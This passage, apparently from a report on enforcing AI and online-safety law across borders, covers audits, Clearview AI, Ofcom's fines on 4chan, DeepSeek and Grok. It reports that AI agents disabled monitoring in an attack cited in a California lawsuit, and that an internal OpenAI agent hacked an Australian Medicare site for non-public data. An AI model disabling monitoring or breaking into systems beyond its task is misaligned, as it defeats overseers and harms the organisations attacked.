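How much a good audit protects a company depends on the type of claim. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the company was careful, so a thorough report with no serious findings is strong evidence for the defence. Under the Product Liability Directive, if the heating app was defective, its maker owes the tenant compensation however careful it was and however good its audits were. The auditors' test results might still help the maker argue that there was no defect.

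A critical report helps the claimant under either rule. If an auditor warned about the heating fault in March and the fire happened in June, the company can hardly say it didn't know. Under the directive, the tenant could ask the court to order the company to disclose that report, and if the company refused, the court could presume the defect.

The California case already shows both uses. The complaint gives the same figure that METR published for the number of agents in the attack, about 700, and cites OpenAI's disclosures that agents had disabled monitoring. In its defence, OpenAI lists the publication of independent reports among the steps it has taken since the attack.

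Courts should consider what the auditor examined. An AAL-1 audit, which relies heavily on trust, shouldn't protect a company against a claim that it concealed something. California's SB 813 leaves judges free to consider what the auditor examined because it doesn't treat an audit as conclusive.

Companies may avoid creating the evidence, or withhold it, as some New York employers did with their bias audits. A company can also have its lawyers commission the audit, and then claim that the report is confidential legal advice. Capital One, a US bank, tried something similar after a large data theft in 2019, when its law firm hired the security company that investigated. A judge ordered Capital One to hand over the report because the bank would have needed a similar investigation even without a lawsuit. AI laws could state that safety audits are never privileged. They could also reduce penalties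 for companies that find a fault and fix it promptly, since looking harder for problems creates more evidence that opponents can use against a company.

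## Can a country's law bind a company abroad that refuses to comply?

A country's law can usually bind a company abroad, since courts generally let a state regulate foreign companies that have a real connection with the country. Collecting money from those companies is much harder. Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites to deal with illegal content and keep children away from pornography. By 20 October 2026, Ofcom, the communications regulator, had issued eleven fines under the Act, and companies had paid two of them.

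### What connects a company to a country

Lawmakers who want to bind companies abroad have to choose what connection to their country brings a company under the law. Selling there is the most obvious one, and Article 2 of the EU's AI Act relies on it. Article 3 of the GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitors how they behave there. Britain kept almost the same wording after it left the EU. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, having a significant number of British users can be enough.

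The AI Act's other connection, the use of a system's output inside the EU, is less common. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, lawmakers wanted to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results. But the wording could cover far more. If somebody in India posts an AI-generated picture on social media that people in Portugal see, the provider of the image generator might come under the Act.

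The Commission has tried to calm these fears by writing in its transparency guidelines that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" downstream use shouldn't be enough on its own. Slaughter and May points out that nobody has explained how a provider would prove this, and that a ban in the terms of use may not suffice. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the US company that scores loan applicants for the Spanish bank, because it knows where its scores go.

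### The representative who isn't there

EU lawmakers anticipated that regulators would need to reach companies abroad. Foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling there, and foreign providers of high-risk systems will have to do the same from December 2027. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

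According to Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, the representative's main duties are to check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keep that documentation available for at least ten years, give regulators the information they ask for, and cooperate if they take action. Regulators can fine representatives who neglect these duties, so a careful representative will want to see the documentation before signing.

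A representative who thinks the provider is violating the Act must resign and tell the regulator why. The regulator gets a useful warning but loses its local contact just as the provider becomes a problem.

The bigger weakness is that a company ignoring the Act has no reason to obey its requirement to appoint a representative. A regulator can fine the company again or ban the product, but the company may ignore those penalties too. Importers of high-risk systems must also check that the provider has a representative. Where there is no importer, as when a vendor sends a credit score to a bank over the internet, the bank could refuse to sign a contract until the vendor appoints one.

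### Clearview AI and four European fines

Clearview AI, based in New York, copies photos of faces from websites and social media. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software finds other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared. In October 2023 Clearview AI said its database held more than 30 billion images. Two years later it claimed more than 60 billion, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

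European regulators had ordered Clearview to stop well before then. Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022. France added 5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't complied, and the Netherlands imposed 30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to 95.7 million euros. Italy also ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires of many foreign companies.

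noyb reports that Clearview didn't challenge any of these decisions in court and simply ignored them, and that the authorities found no way to enforce them. It is a campaign group with a case against the company, but there is no sign of any payment. The database roughly doubled during a period when several countries had banned Clearview from collecting their residents' faces.

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties to the usual fines, and Austria has done so. Prosecutors can pursue managers personally and use the EU's procedures for cross-border crime, which Schrems noted are available even for minor crimes such as bike theft. If the complaint succeeds, Clearview's executives could face prison, especially if they travel to Europe.

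Prosecuting Clearview's managers would avoid the problem that the company has little in Europe to seize. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and they would need to prove a crime, which is harder than proving a breach of data protection rules. The threat of prosecution may also not deter a manager who is willing to stay out of Europe.

### The one fine Clearview fought

Clearview did contest its British fine. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, overturned the fine and the order. The tribunal thought UK data protection law did not apply to Clearview's work because its customers were foreign police forces and government agencies.

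The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the tribunal accepted three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal. It found that Clearview's processing related to monitoring UK residents, and that working for foreign governments didn't exempt the company.

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal in October 2026. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* summarises the arguments. Clearview says the law covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves, and that it merely supplies a search tool. It told the court that 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies, and that the rest also work in law enforcement or national security. It also says the deletion order would put it out of business. The regulator replies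 that gathering and organising the photos already amounts to monitoring, and it quotes Clearview's own marketing about "human activities and behavioral trends". *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case, argued that serving foreign police does not exempt a company. There was no sign of a judgment by early December.

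Clearview's distinction between the toolmaker and the user would suit many AI companies. A US firm that sold software for watching warehouse workers could say that the warehouse operator does the monitoring. If the Court of Appeal accepts the distinction, the UK regulator might have to pursue each customer separately, and some will be foreign governments outside its jurisdiction.

Even if the regulator won, the case would go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the rules and, if so, how much it should pay. If the tribunal upheld the fine, which the regulator imposed more than four years ago, the regulator would still have to collect the money in New York.

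### British Columbia's answer

Canadian judges have been clearer about how far their law reaches. Privacy commissioners there jointly investigated Clearview and told it in February 2021 to stop collecting images of Canadians' faces and delete those it held. Clearview refused, so British Columbia's commissioner made those demands a legal order. The company argued in court that the province had no power over it, noting that it had stopped marketing its product there in July 2020.

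The province's Court of Appeal rejected this on 18 February 2026. Feltrin (2026) explains in *Beyond BC* that the judges looked for a "real and substantial connection" between Clearview and the province, and found one because the company had kept collecting images of local people's faces after it stopped selling there. They thought the location of servers and offices matters less than it used to.

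Clearview couldn't leave British Columbia out of its collection, and the court treated this as a reason to apply the province's law. A company that needs faces from everywhere must include British Columbia. The judges also worried that Clearview's position would make any company that gathered personal data from the global internet immune from local privacy laws. Their concern seems right, because the people in the photos never visited Clearview's website or agreed to anything, and it would be odd if they had less protection than its customers.

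The Canadian court called the deletion order reasonable and enforceable. It may well be enforceable in Canada, but the database belongs to a company in the United States, where the court has no power to delete it directly.

### Two paid fines out of eleven

Ofcom's record is a good comparison with the Clearview case because most of Ofcom's cases involve much simpler facts, such as whether a pornography site checks ages.

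Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, gave the figures to a committee of MPs on 20 October 2026. Nine of the eleven fines were unpaid, as LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* reports, although one of these was under appeal and another wasn't due yet. But many of the companies that hadn't paid had changed something:

- Two pornography companies had introduced effective age checks.
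- Four services had blocked visitors from the UK.
- Three were still available in the UK without having dealt with the risks.

In a radio interview soon afterwards, Dawes said that nine of the eleven companies had either added protections or left the UK. LBC's *Ofcom 'chasing down' unpaid social media fines* puts the fines at £7 million in total, up from more than £3 million by March, when Ofcom had recovered only £55,000. Hoddinott and Storey, in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, understood that all of the £55,000 came from Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site.

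Dawes told MPs that the real test was whether companies did what was needed to protect the public. That is a reasonable test. If the aim is to keep British children off a website, a site that blocks British visitors has achieved it, except for children who know how to disguise their location. But if Clearview blocked British visitors, it would stop people in Britain from searching its database without protecting the British people whose faces are in it. Blocking a country's users also wouldn't protect its computers from an AI agent that breaks into them from abroad.

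Leaving a market doesn't spare a company from fines, either. Ofcom fined the provider of fapello.com £630,000 in July even though the site had blocked UK visitors after the regulator began enforcement. It has since fined four more pornography providers whose sites had also blocked the UK a total of £875,000, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*. Ofcom presumably wants to discourage companies from breaking the rules until they get caught and then leaving, but a company that has given up its British customers has even less reason to pay.

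Whether Ofcom can collect a fine depends largely on whether the company has assets in the UK. Ofcom describes both cases in *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine*. If the company has UK assets, Ofcom asks a British court to confirm the debt and can then have bailiffs seize and sell those assets. If it doesn't, Ofcom may need foreign police and private investigators to find out who owns the business, because some companies register in places that publish very little information. Ofcom then needs a foreign court that is willing to recognise the British judgment.

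### The hamster and the judge

4chan, an American message board with more than 20 million visitors a month, has been the most defiant of Ofcom's targets. About 7% of its visitors are in Britain, a figure 4chan has used to attract advertisers. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risks from illegal content. 4chan didn't respond, so Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October, plus daily penalties. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, including £450,000 for having no age checks.

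4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated cartoon of a giant hamster. He also wrote that 4chan operates only in the United States and breaks no law there, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's director of enforcement, compared the site to a foreign company selling unsafe toys to British children.

By then 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had sued Ofcom in a case filed in Washington in August 2025. Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026) sets out their claims. They argued that Ofcom's emailed demands had no legal effect because the regulator had bypassed a treaty between the UK and the US, and that the Online Safety Act violated their constitutional rights, including free speech. They also argued that Ofcom had lost its immunity as a state body because it charges companies fees, which they called a commercial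 activity.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' lawsuit against Ofcom, the UK internet regulator, on 15 September 2026. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, and he found that Ofcom qualified. He expressed no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights, according to the extracts in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). He wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword" by suing Ofcom, when they could use them only to defend themselves.

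The forums may not need to sue Ofcom. They say they have nothing abroad, so Contreras noted that Ofcom would probably have to come to the United States to enforce any judgment against them. They could then defend themselves in an American court. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes Contreras's further remarks that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution and don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all.

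Both sides claimed more than they had won. An Ofcom spokesperson said the court had acknowledged the regulator's right to investigate breaches of UK law (The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*), but the court had only decided that nobody could sue Ofcom there. Byrne treats the judge's remarks as settling the matter, although he accepts that they weren't part of the ruling and so don't bind other judges. Even so, his prediction is probably correct. Dawes herself told MPs that Ofcom wouldn't recover every fine if foreign courts obstructed it.

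### Why judges won't collect another country's fines

Contreras was referring to an old rule, which John Marshall, chief justice of the US Supreme Court, stated in 1825 as "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." British judges follow much the same rule, so an American agency that asked a London court to enforce a fine would normally fail too.

A fine is a use of state power. If a sheriff in Delaware seized 4chan's bank account to pay Ofcom, Delaware would be using its police to enforce a British policy that nobody in Delaware had voted for. Judges also don't want to choose which countries' policies to enforce. A court that collected fines for Britain but not for Iran would be making foreign policy, which is a job for governments. Governments that trust each other can agree to collect each other's penalties, and EU members do this for some fines. The United States has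 no such agreement with Britain or the EU for online safety or AI.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a penalty. The leading case, *Huntington v. Attrill*, began with an unpaid loan. Under a New York law, directors who signed a false statement about their company's finances became personally liable for its debts. Huntington, a lender, won a judgment of about $100,000 against a director named Attrill and then tried to collect in Maryland and Canada. Attrill objected that the judgment was a penalty.

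The US Supreme Court ruled against Attrill in 1892. It asked whether the law punished a wrong against the public or gave a remedy to the person who suffered the loss. Huntington was recovering money he had lent, so the judgment wasn't a penalty, even though the law was harsh on directors. The judges in London who heard the Canadian appeal reached the same conclusion a year later.

AI Act fines fail this test badly, because the money goes to public funds and the maximum depends on the company's turnover rather than on anyone's loss.

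### Private claims travel better

An injured person with a damages award has a much better chance of collecting abroad than a regulator with a fine. Suppose a Spanish court orders the American maker of a faulty heating app to pay 80,000 euros to the tenant in Seville whose flat burned as a result. No treaty makes American courts accept the award, but most states have laws for recognising foreign money judgments. A judge there normally wouldn't retry the case, but would check that the Spanish court had a proper basis for jurisdiction over the company, that the company received notice and a fair hearing, and that the result didn't offend basic local principles. The tenant could then collect like any local creditor.

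These laws usually exclude fines and taxes. If a Spanish regulator fined the same company 80,000 euros over the same fire, it would probably collect nothing.

| What the Spanish court or regulator has decided | The company has assets in Spain | Everything the company owns is in the US |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator's fine | Officials can seize the assets | An American court will normally refuse to help |
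| Damages for a fire | The tenant can have the assets seized | An American court will probably help if the Spanish process was fair |
| Damages for something a chatbot said about a person | The person can have the assets seized | An American court may refuse on free-speech grounds |

US courts can refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1995 a federal court in Washington refused on this ground to enforce a £240,000 libel award made by an English jury in 1992. Congress wrote a similar rule into law in 2010 for all foreign libel judgments. AI companies already argue that some of what their models produce is speech, so they will probably try this defence more widely.

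The distinction between fines and damages matters little to the refused loan applicant unless thousands of applicants sue together, because a lawyer in the United States would cost more than the applicant lost.

People can also sue a company in its home courts, and Clearview has taken those cases more seriously. It ignored the regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands, but in the United States it negotiated a settlement with people who sued over the use of their photos. The deal would have given them a share in the company's value instead of ordinary cash payments. An appeal court has since cancelled it because the judges wanted a representative of the nationwide group to agree before a lower court approved such comparatively "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. The claimants are still waiting for their money,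 and Clearview still has to defend the case in court.

### Two bills that would give 4chan its sword

Congress is considering two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, that could reverse the result in the 4chan case. Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, says either bill would remove immunity from foreign "censors" and let Americans who receive their orders sue them in federal court (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*). Contreras noted in his judgment that Congress could remove this immunity, within constitutional limits.

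Under either bill, a regulator that sends a demand to an American company could face a lawsuit, whereas at present it risks only being ignored. A small regulator might decide that writing to American companies wasn't worth the legal fees. The bills would make little difference to whether Ofcom's fines are paid, because American courts would probably refuse to collect them anyway.

How far this would protect AI companies depends on what counts as censorship. A demand for records of a credit-scoring test doesn't look like censorship, but a determined lawyer would argue that it is connected to orders that might, such as an order to stop a chatbot from giving certain answers.

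The bills look like a mistake even from an American point of view. US agencies often pursue foreign companies for bribery, fraud and breaches of sanctions. If Congress exposed Ofcom to lawsuits in Washington, Parliament could do the same to those agencies in London.

### What the refusers get right

Companies that refuse to comply have a serious case. 4chan's owners can't vote in Britain and say they have no staff or equipment there. If every country could regulate any website its residents can open, a forum run by a handful of people would have to follow nearly 200 sets of rules, some of which contradict each other. Large companies can pay lawyers to sort this out. Slaughter and May warns that the AI Act's rule on output could create an "open-ended risk" for smaller providers outside the EU, and that some providers may withhold features or whole products from European customers.

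If American courts had to collect a British fine for missing age checks, it would be hard to explain why they shouldn't also collect a Chinese fine for a chatbot that discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre. This is the best reason to keep the old rule against enforcing foreign penalties, even though it lets Clearview avoid paying its fines.

The constitutional argument is weaker than Byrne suggests. Most of the £520,000 fine was for having no age checks, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. 4chan could reply that it isn't mainly a pornography site, and the demand for a written risk assessment raises different issues. But no American court has yet accepted the First Amendment argument in 4chan's case.

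Whether a company has consented to a country's rules also depends on what it does. 4chan told advertisers about its British audience, and it could have blocked that audience, as Kiwi Farms did at first. A vendor that signs a contract with a Spanish bank has chosen to do business in Spain. Clearview has the weakest grounds for objecting that it never agreed to foreign rules, because it collected billions of photos without asking the people in them.

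The share of fines left unpaid, 9 out of 11, also makes defiance look more common than it is, because regulators mostly fine companies that have already failed to cooperate. Byrne writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He may be counting only open refusals, and some of the other platforms may have done very little to comply.

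### The breach Australia didn't know about

A regulator can only pursue a company for something it knows about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government found out 12 weeks later from an OpenAI email.

The website publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get private data from another health agency, the agent hacked into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the emails and texts, released in parliament, that these dates come from.

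OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It first told someone in Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, Canberra time, when it emailed an address that the agency running Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Staff didn't look at the message until the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email, so Australia was also responsible for a little of the delay.

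OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was "deeply disappointed" by the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems hadn't detected anything, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, but conceded that it should have told them much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

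OpenAI has been more cooperative than 4chan. It apologised, sent an executive to Sydney to answer questions, and has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but it decided for itself when to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they can currently choose whether to notify the authorities, and that they would welcome a law requiring it (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*).

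In November Albanese accepted a review's recommendations that Australia take several steps, including making it compulsory to report cyber incidents and misbehaving AI. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he also promised a regulator that could test models independently and impose significant penalties. A reporting deadline would have helped in this case, because OpenAI knew about the breach for a month and no rule covered what it should do. A deadline would help less with a company that kept quiet, unless Australia got better at detecting break-ins itself. The government doesn't plan to introduce the bill until 2027.

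## What makes an unwilling company comply?

A company that dislikes a foreign law can comply with it, ignore it or leave the country. Its decision depends mostly on how much it would lose in each case. A government that can't collect its fines may still be able to change those losses in other ways.

### What each choice costs

Suppose complying with the law costs a company C a year. If it ignores the law, it faces a fine F with probability p, but the government can collect only a share r of the fine. It also has a probability b of losing the market and the yearly profit V it earns there. The expected cost of ignoring the law is therefore p × r × F + b × V. Leaving the market costs V, so a company that cares only about money will comply, ignore the law or leave, whichever is cheapest.

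Two imaginary companies would each spend €20 million a year to comply, and each has an 80% chance of a €100 million fine if it refuses. The small one earns €5 million a year in Europe, owns nothing there and has a 10% chance of losing the market. The large one earns €3 billion a year there, owns plenty of European assets and has a 2% chance of losing the market.

| | Comply | Ignore the law | Leave |
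|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | €20m | 0.8 × 0 × €100m + 0.1 × €5m = **€0.5m** | €5m |
| Large company | **€20m** | 0.8 × 1 × €100m + 0.02 × €3,000m = €140m | €3,000m |

The large company complies with the law, but the small one ignores it. A fine ten times bigger wouldn't change the small company's decision, because the government would still collect nothing. Even if a block were certain, the company wouldn't comply, since it would rather lose €5 million than spend €20 million. Reducing the cost of compliance might change its decision. If the paperwork and an audit cost €400,000, it would comply even at the present low risk of a block.

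The large company would comply even if nobody ever fined it, because a 2% chance of losing the market is already an expected loss of €60 million. Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern. In June 2026, after months of requests, it agreed to share its Mythos model with the EU, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. That was about two months before the Commission could demand access, although Anthropic may have had other reasons.

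The model treats each year separately, although a regulator can fine a company repeatedly and a company can spend years in court before it pays anything. It counts only money, so it can't account for an owner who refuses on principle or a manager who fears arrest. It also assumes that a company earns its profit where the affected people live. Clearview doesn't, so losing the British market would cost it nothing. Finally, the numbers depend on one another. A government is less likely to block a service that millions of its voters use, so a large V often comes with a small b.

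### The Italian block that didn't block

In late January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how its new chatbot used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR didn't apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records this reply and rejects it because people in Italy could still use the website. The regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data immediately. It also found that the company kept the data in China without the required safeguards and had no representative in the EU.

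The regulator announced that it had blocked DeepSeek, but only internet providers could have cut off the website, and the order didn't bind them. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italian law allowed authorities to order providers to block pirated football and illegal betting, but had no such rule for privacy violations. The regulator wrote about the offence to an association of providers that didn't include the biggest ones. The association was willing to talk but didn't block anything.

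Italy's competition authority had more success with the same company. In April 2025 it began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot makes things up. DeepSeek asked to see the file, attended a hearing and offered commitments, which the authority accepted that December. According to the decision (AGCM, 2025), the company has no offices outside China, and the chatbot still replied when officials wrote to it in Italian on 10 December, more than ten months after the supposed block.

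According to a summary by the lawyers' network GALA, DeepSeek promised to add a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, provide terms of use in Italian, and work on reducing errors, all within 90 days. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, confirmed in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) that the warnings had appeared. It closed the case without finding a violation.

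DeepSeek probably treated the two regulators differently because adding a translated warning takes little work, while keeping Italians' data out of China would mean running the service differently, perhaps on new servers in Europe. Anyone can check the warning by opening the website, but verifying the promise to reduce errors would take a proper evaluation.

South Korea also got DeepSeek to cooperate. In February 2025, its privacy regulator advised the company to withdraw its app until it met Korean law, and DeepSeek did so, according to Tweakers' *DeepSeek-app is niet langer te downloaden in Zuid-Korea vanwege privacywet*. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the web version remained available. DeepSeek had admitted neglecting some of the country's rules, and the service was fully restored by the end of April, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek*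 (2026).

### Three weeks without Grok

Several Asian governments got a quicker result with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into his social network X. Users had discovered that a short prompt could produce sexualised pictures of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed within a day, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* that these were the first countries to block it. The Philippines soon did the same.

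All three countries had restored access to Grok by early February. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) puts this in late January, but Indonesia seems to have taken a week longer. An Indonesian official announced on 1 February that Grok could return "conditionally", after X promised in writing to take concrete steps against misuse, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Malaysia received similar promises, and xAI told the Philippines that it would exclude pornography completely, The News reports. Indonesia warned that it would suspend Grok again if it found violations.

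The blocks probably helped, but they were not the only pressure on X. Governments around the world were criticising the company at the same time, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation of it that January, as Help Net Security notes. The three countries also restored access to Grok largely on the basis of promises. Testing the image tool first would have been better, and a small team could have done it in a day.

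### Going through app stores, payment firms and hosts

A regulator that can't reach a foreign company can put pressure on the businesses that connect it to its customers. Apple and Google, for example, have large profits and many assets in Europe, so they are much easier to fine than DeepSeek.

In May 2025, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from Germany, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek didn't comply, and on 27 June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, press release, 2025).

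Apple and Google both refused to remove DeepSeek's apps. *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre* points out that Apple has often removed apps quickly when Chinese authorities asked. The regulator now plans to use the complaint procedure the Act requires of platforms, and then an independent dispute body. That body's decisions aren't binding, so the apps could stay in German stores for a long time. The request was weak because, under the Act, a notice like the regulator's only obliges a platform to review the content and decide for itself, whereas a platform that ignores a binding order risks a penalty.

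On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on "nudification" apps began, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep these apps away from users, The Brussels Times reports. Companies that break the ban itself can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early to know whether the questions have had any effect.

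Payment companies can be more powerful than regulators. In December 2020 Mastercard and Visa stopped handling payments on Pornhub after a newspaper column described videos of rape and child abuse there. Within days, and without a court order, Pornhub took down every video from unverified users, which was most of its library. But payment companies can't put this pressure on a free chatbot like DeepSeek's, because its users don't pay for it.

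Hosting and security companies can take a site offline, though often only briefly. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, dropped the forum Kiwi Farms in September 2022 because it feared for the lives of people the forum's users were harassing. The forum found other suppliers and came back online. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, ask a court to order payment, advertising and internet companies to stop serving a site. The order binds only companies that British courts can punish.

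### Going through the customer

A regulator can also punish the local organisation that uses a foreign system. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview's software unlawfully, and it didn't need an American court to collect the fine.

This approach would work well for the Spanish loan. Suppose a few Spanish banks provide all of the small company's €5 million profit, and their supervisor won't let them use a scoring system that nobody has audited. The company's chance of losing the market if it refuses an audit rises from 10% to nearly 100%. It would now accept an audit costing €500,000 or even €4 million, though it would still leave rather than spend €20 million. The banks could write the audit and a right to documents into their contracts without having to understand the model themselves.

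The approach is weaker when the supplier has more bargaining power than the customer. A medium-sized bank that builds its customer service on a leading general-purpose model can't dictate terms to a supplier like OpenAI. It may also be unfair to fine the bank for failing to disclose something it had no way to discover.

Governments can make an audit a condition of buying from a company. American agencies buy cloud computing under the FedRAMP programme, which requires security checks, usually by an accredited outside assessor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all went through it because federal contracts were worth the trouble. This is probably the least controversial way to get a company to accept an audit, since no company has a right to sell to the government.

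Refusing to use a company's product can have little effect on its behavior. Australia, Taiwan, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands all barred officials from using DeepSeek, according to Newsmax. The bans may have protected government secrets, but there is no sign that they changed how the company handles data. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so the company lost little money.

Insurers can make demands that regulators can't. The best international example comes from shipping. From December 2022, the G7 countries and the EU allowed their insurers to cover shipments of Russian crude oil only if the oil sold for $60 a barrel or less. Western insurers covered most of the world's tankers, so the rule affected ships that Western governments had no power over. Russia responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. AI companies could similarly evade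 a requirement to carry insurance from an approved insurer. Their systems don't pass through harbours where officials could check the insurance certificate, but a customer such as a bank could check it before signing a contract.

### Threatening the managers

French police investigating crimes committed on the messaging service Telegram arrested its head, Pavel Durov, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. He denied any wrongdoing. The next month Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of suspected criminals in response to valid legal requests. It granted 14 such requests from the United States in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 over the full year.

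That change depended on Durov flying to France. Threatening local staff can also backfire, as it did in Brazil the same month. After X refused a Supreme Court judge's orders to suspend certain accounts, the judge threatened to arrest the company's representative. X then closed its Brazilian office, which left the court with nobody to deal with.

The judge blocked X on 30 August. He also seized about 18 million reais ($3 million) from the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's SpaceX. In the model's terms, he raised r by treating two of Musk's companies as one. X gave in after a little over five weeks, suspending the accounts, naming a new representative and paying its fines. The seizure was effective but hard to defend, because Starlink had other shareholders and hadn't broken the original orders.

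### How American inspectors got into China

The strongest evidence that threatening a company's access to a market can make it comply comes from accounting. American law requires the PCAOB, which supervises auditors, to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States, wherever the firm is. China refused for years to let the inspectors see its auditors' files, citing national sovereignty and state secrets. A 2013 agreement to share documents for investigations achieved little. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept raising money from American investors.

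In 2020 the Nasdaq-listed Chinese coffee chain Luckin turned out to have invented more than $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban US trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) couldn't inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB declared that it couldn't inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. By the summer of 2022 more than 150 Chinese companies were on the SEC's list of companies that could face a ban.

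China signed an agreement in August 2022 under which the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff could see complete files and interview the people who had worked on them. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They examined eight audits by two firms and found that in seven the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

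The timing makes it very likely that the threat of delisting changed the minds of China's leaders, though they never said so. China had blocked access for over a decade, and granted it less than two years after the Act. The penalty was also well designed, because it was automatic, so Chinese officials couldn't expect to negotiate its removal, and because it would hurt companies with influence in Beijing.

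Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, did not give in. Two weeks before the agreement, they announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They could raise money elsewhere, so the New York listing was worth little to them.

The EU could copy this for AI with a rule that automatically bars a provider from the market after it has refused inspection for a fixed period. At present the Commission decides case by case whether to restrict a model, which gives a company and its government time to lobby. But China wanted American capital more than the United States wanted Chinese listings, and it is less clear whether Europe could do without the best American models for longer than the companies could do without the European market.

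### Models that anybody can download

Most of these methods fail once a company has published its model's weights, as DeepSeek does with its main models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model and pass on copies, and the company can't switch those copies off. Weights are also hard to recover, as Meta found with its LLaMA model. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta got some websites to take down their copies, but others stayed available.

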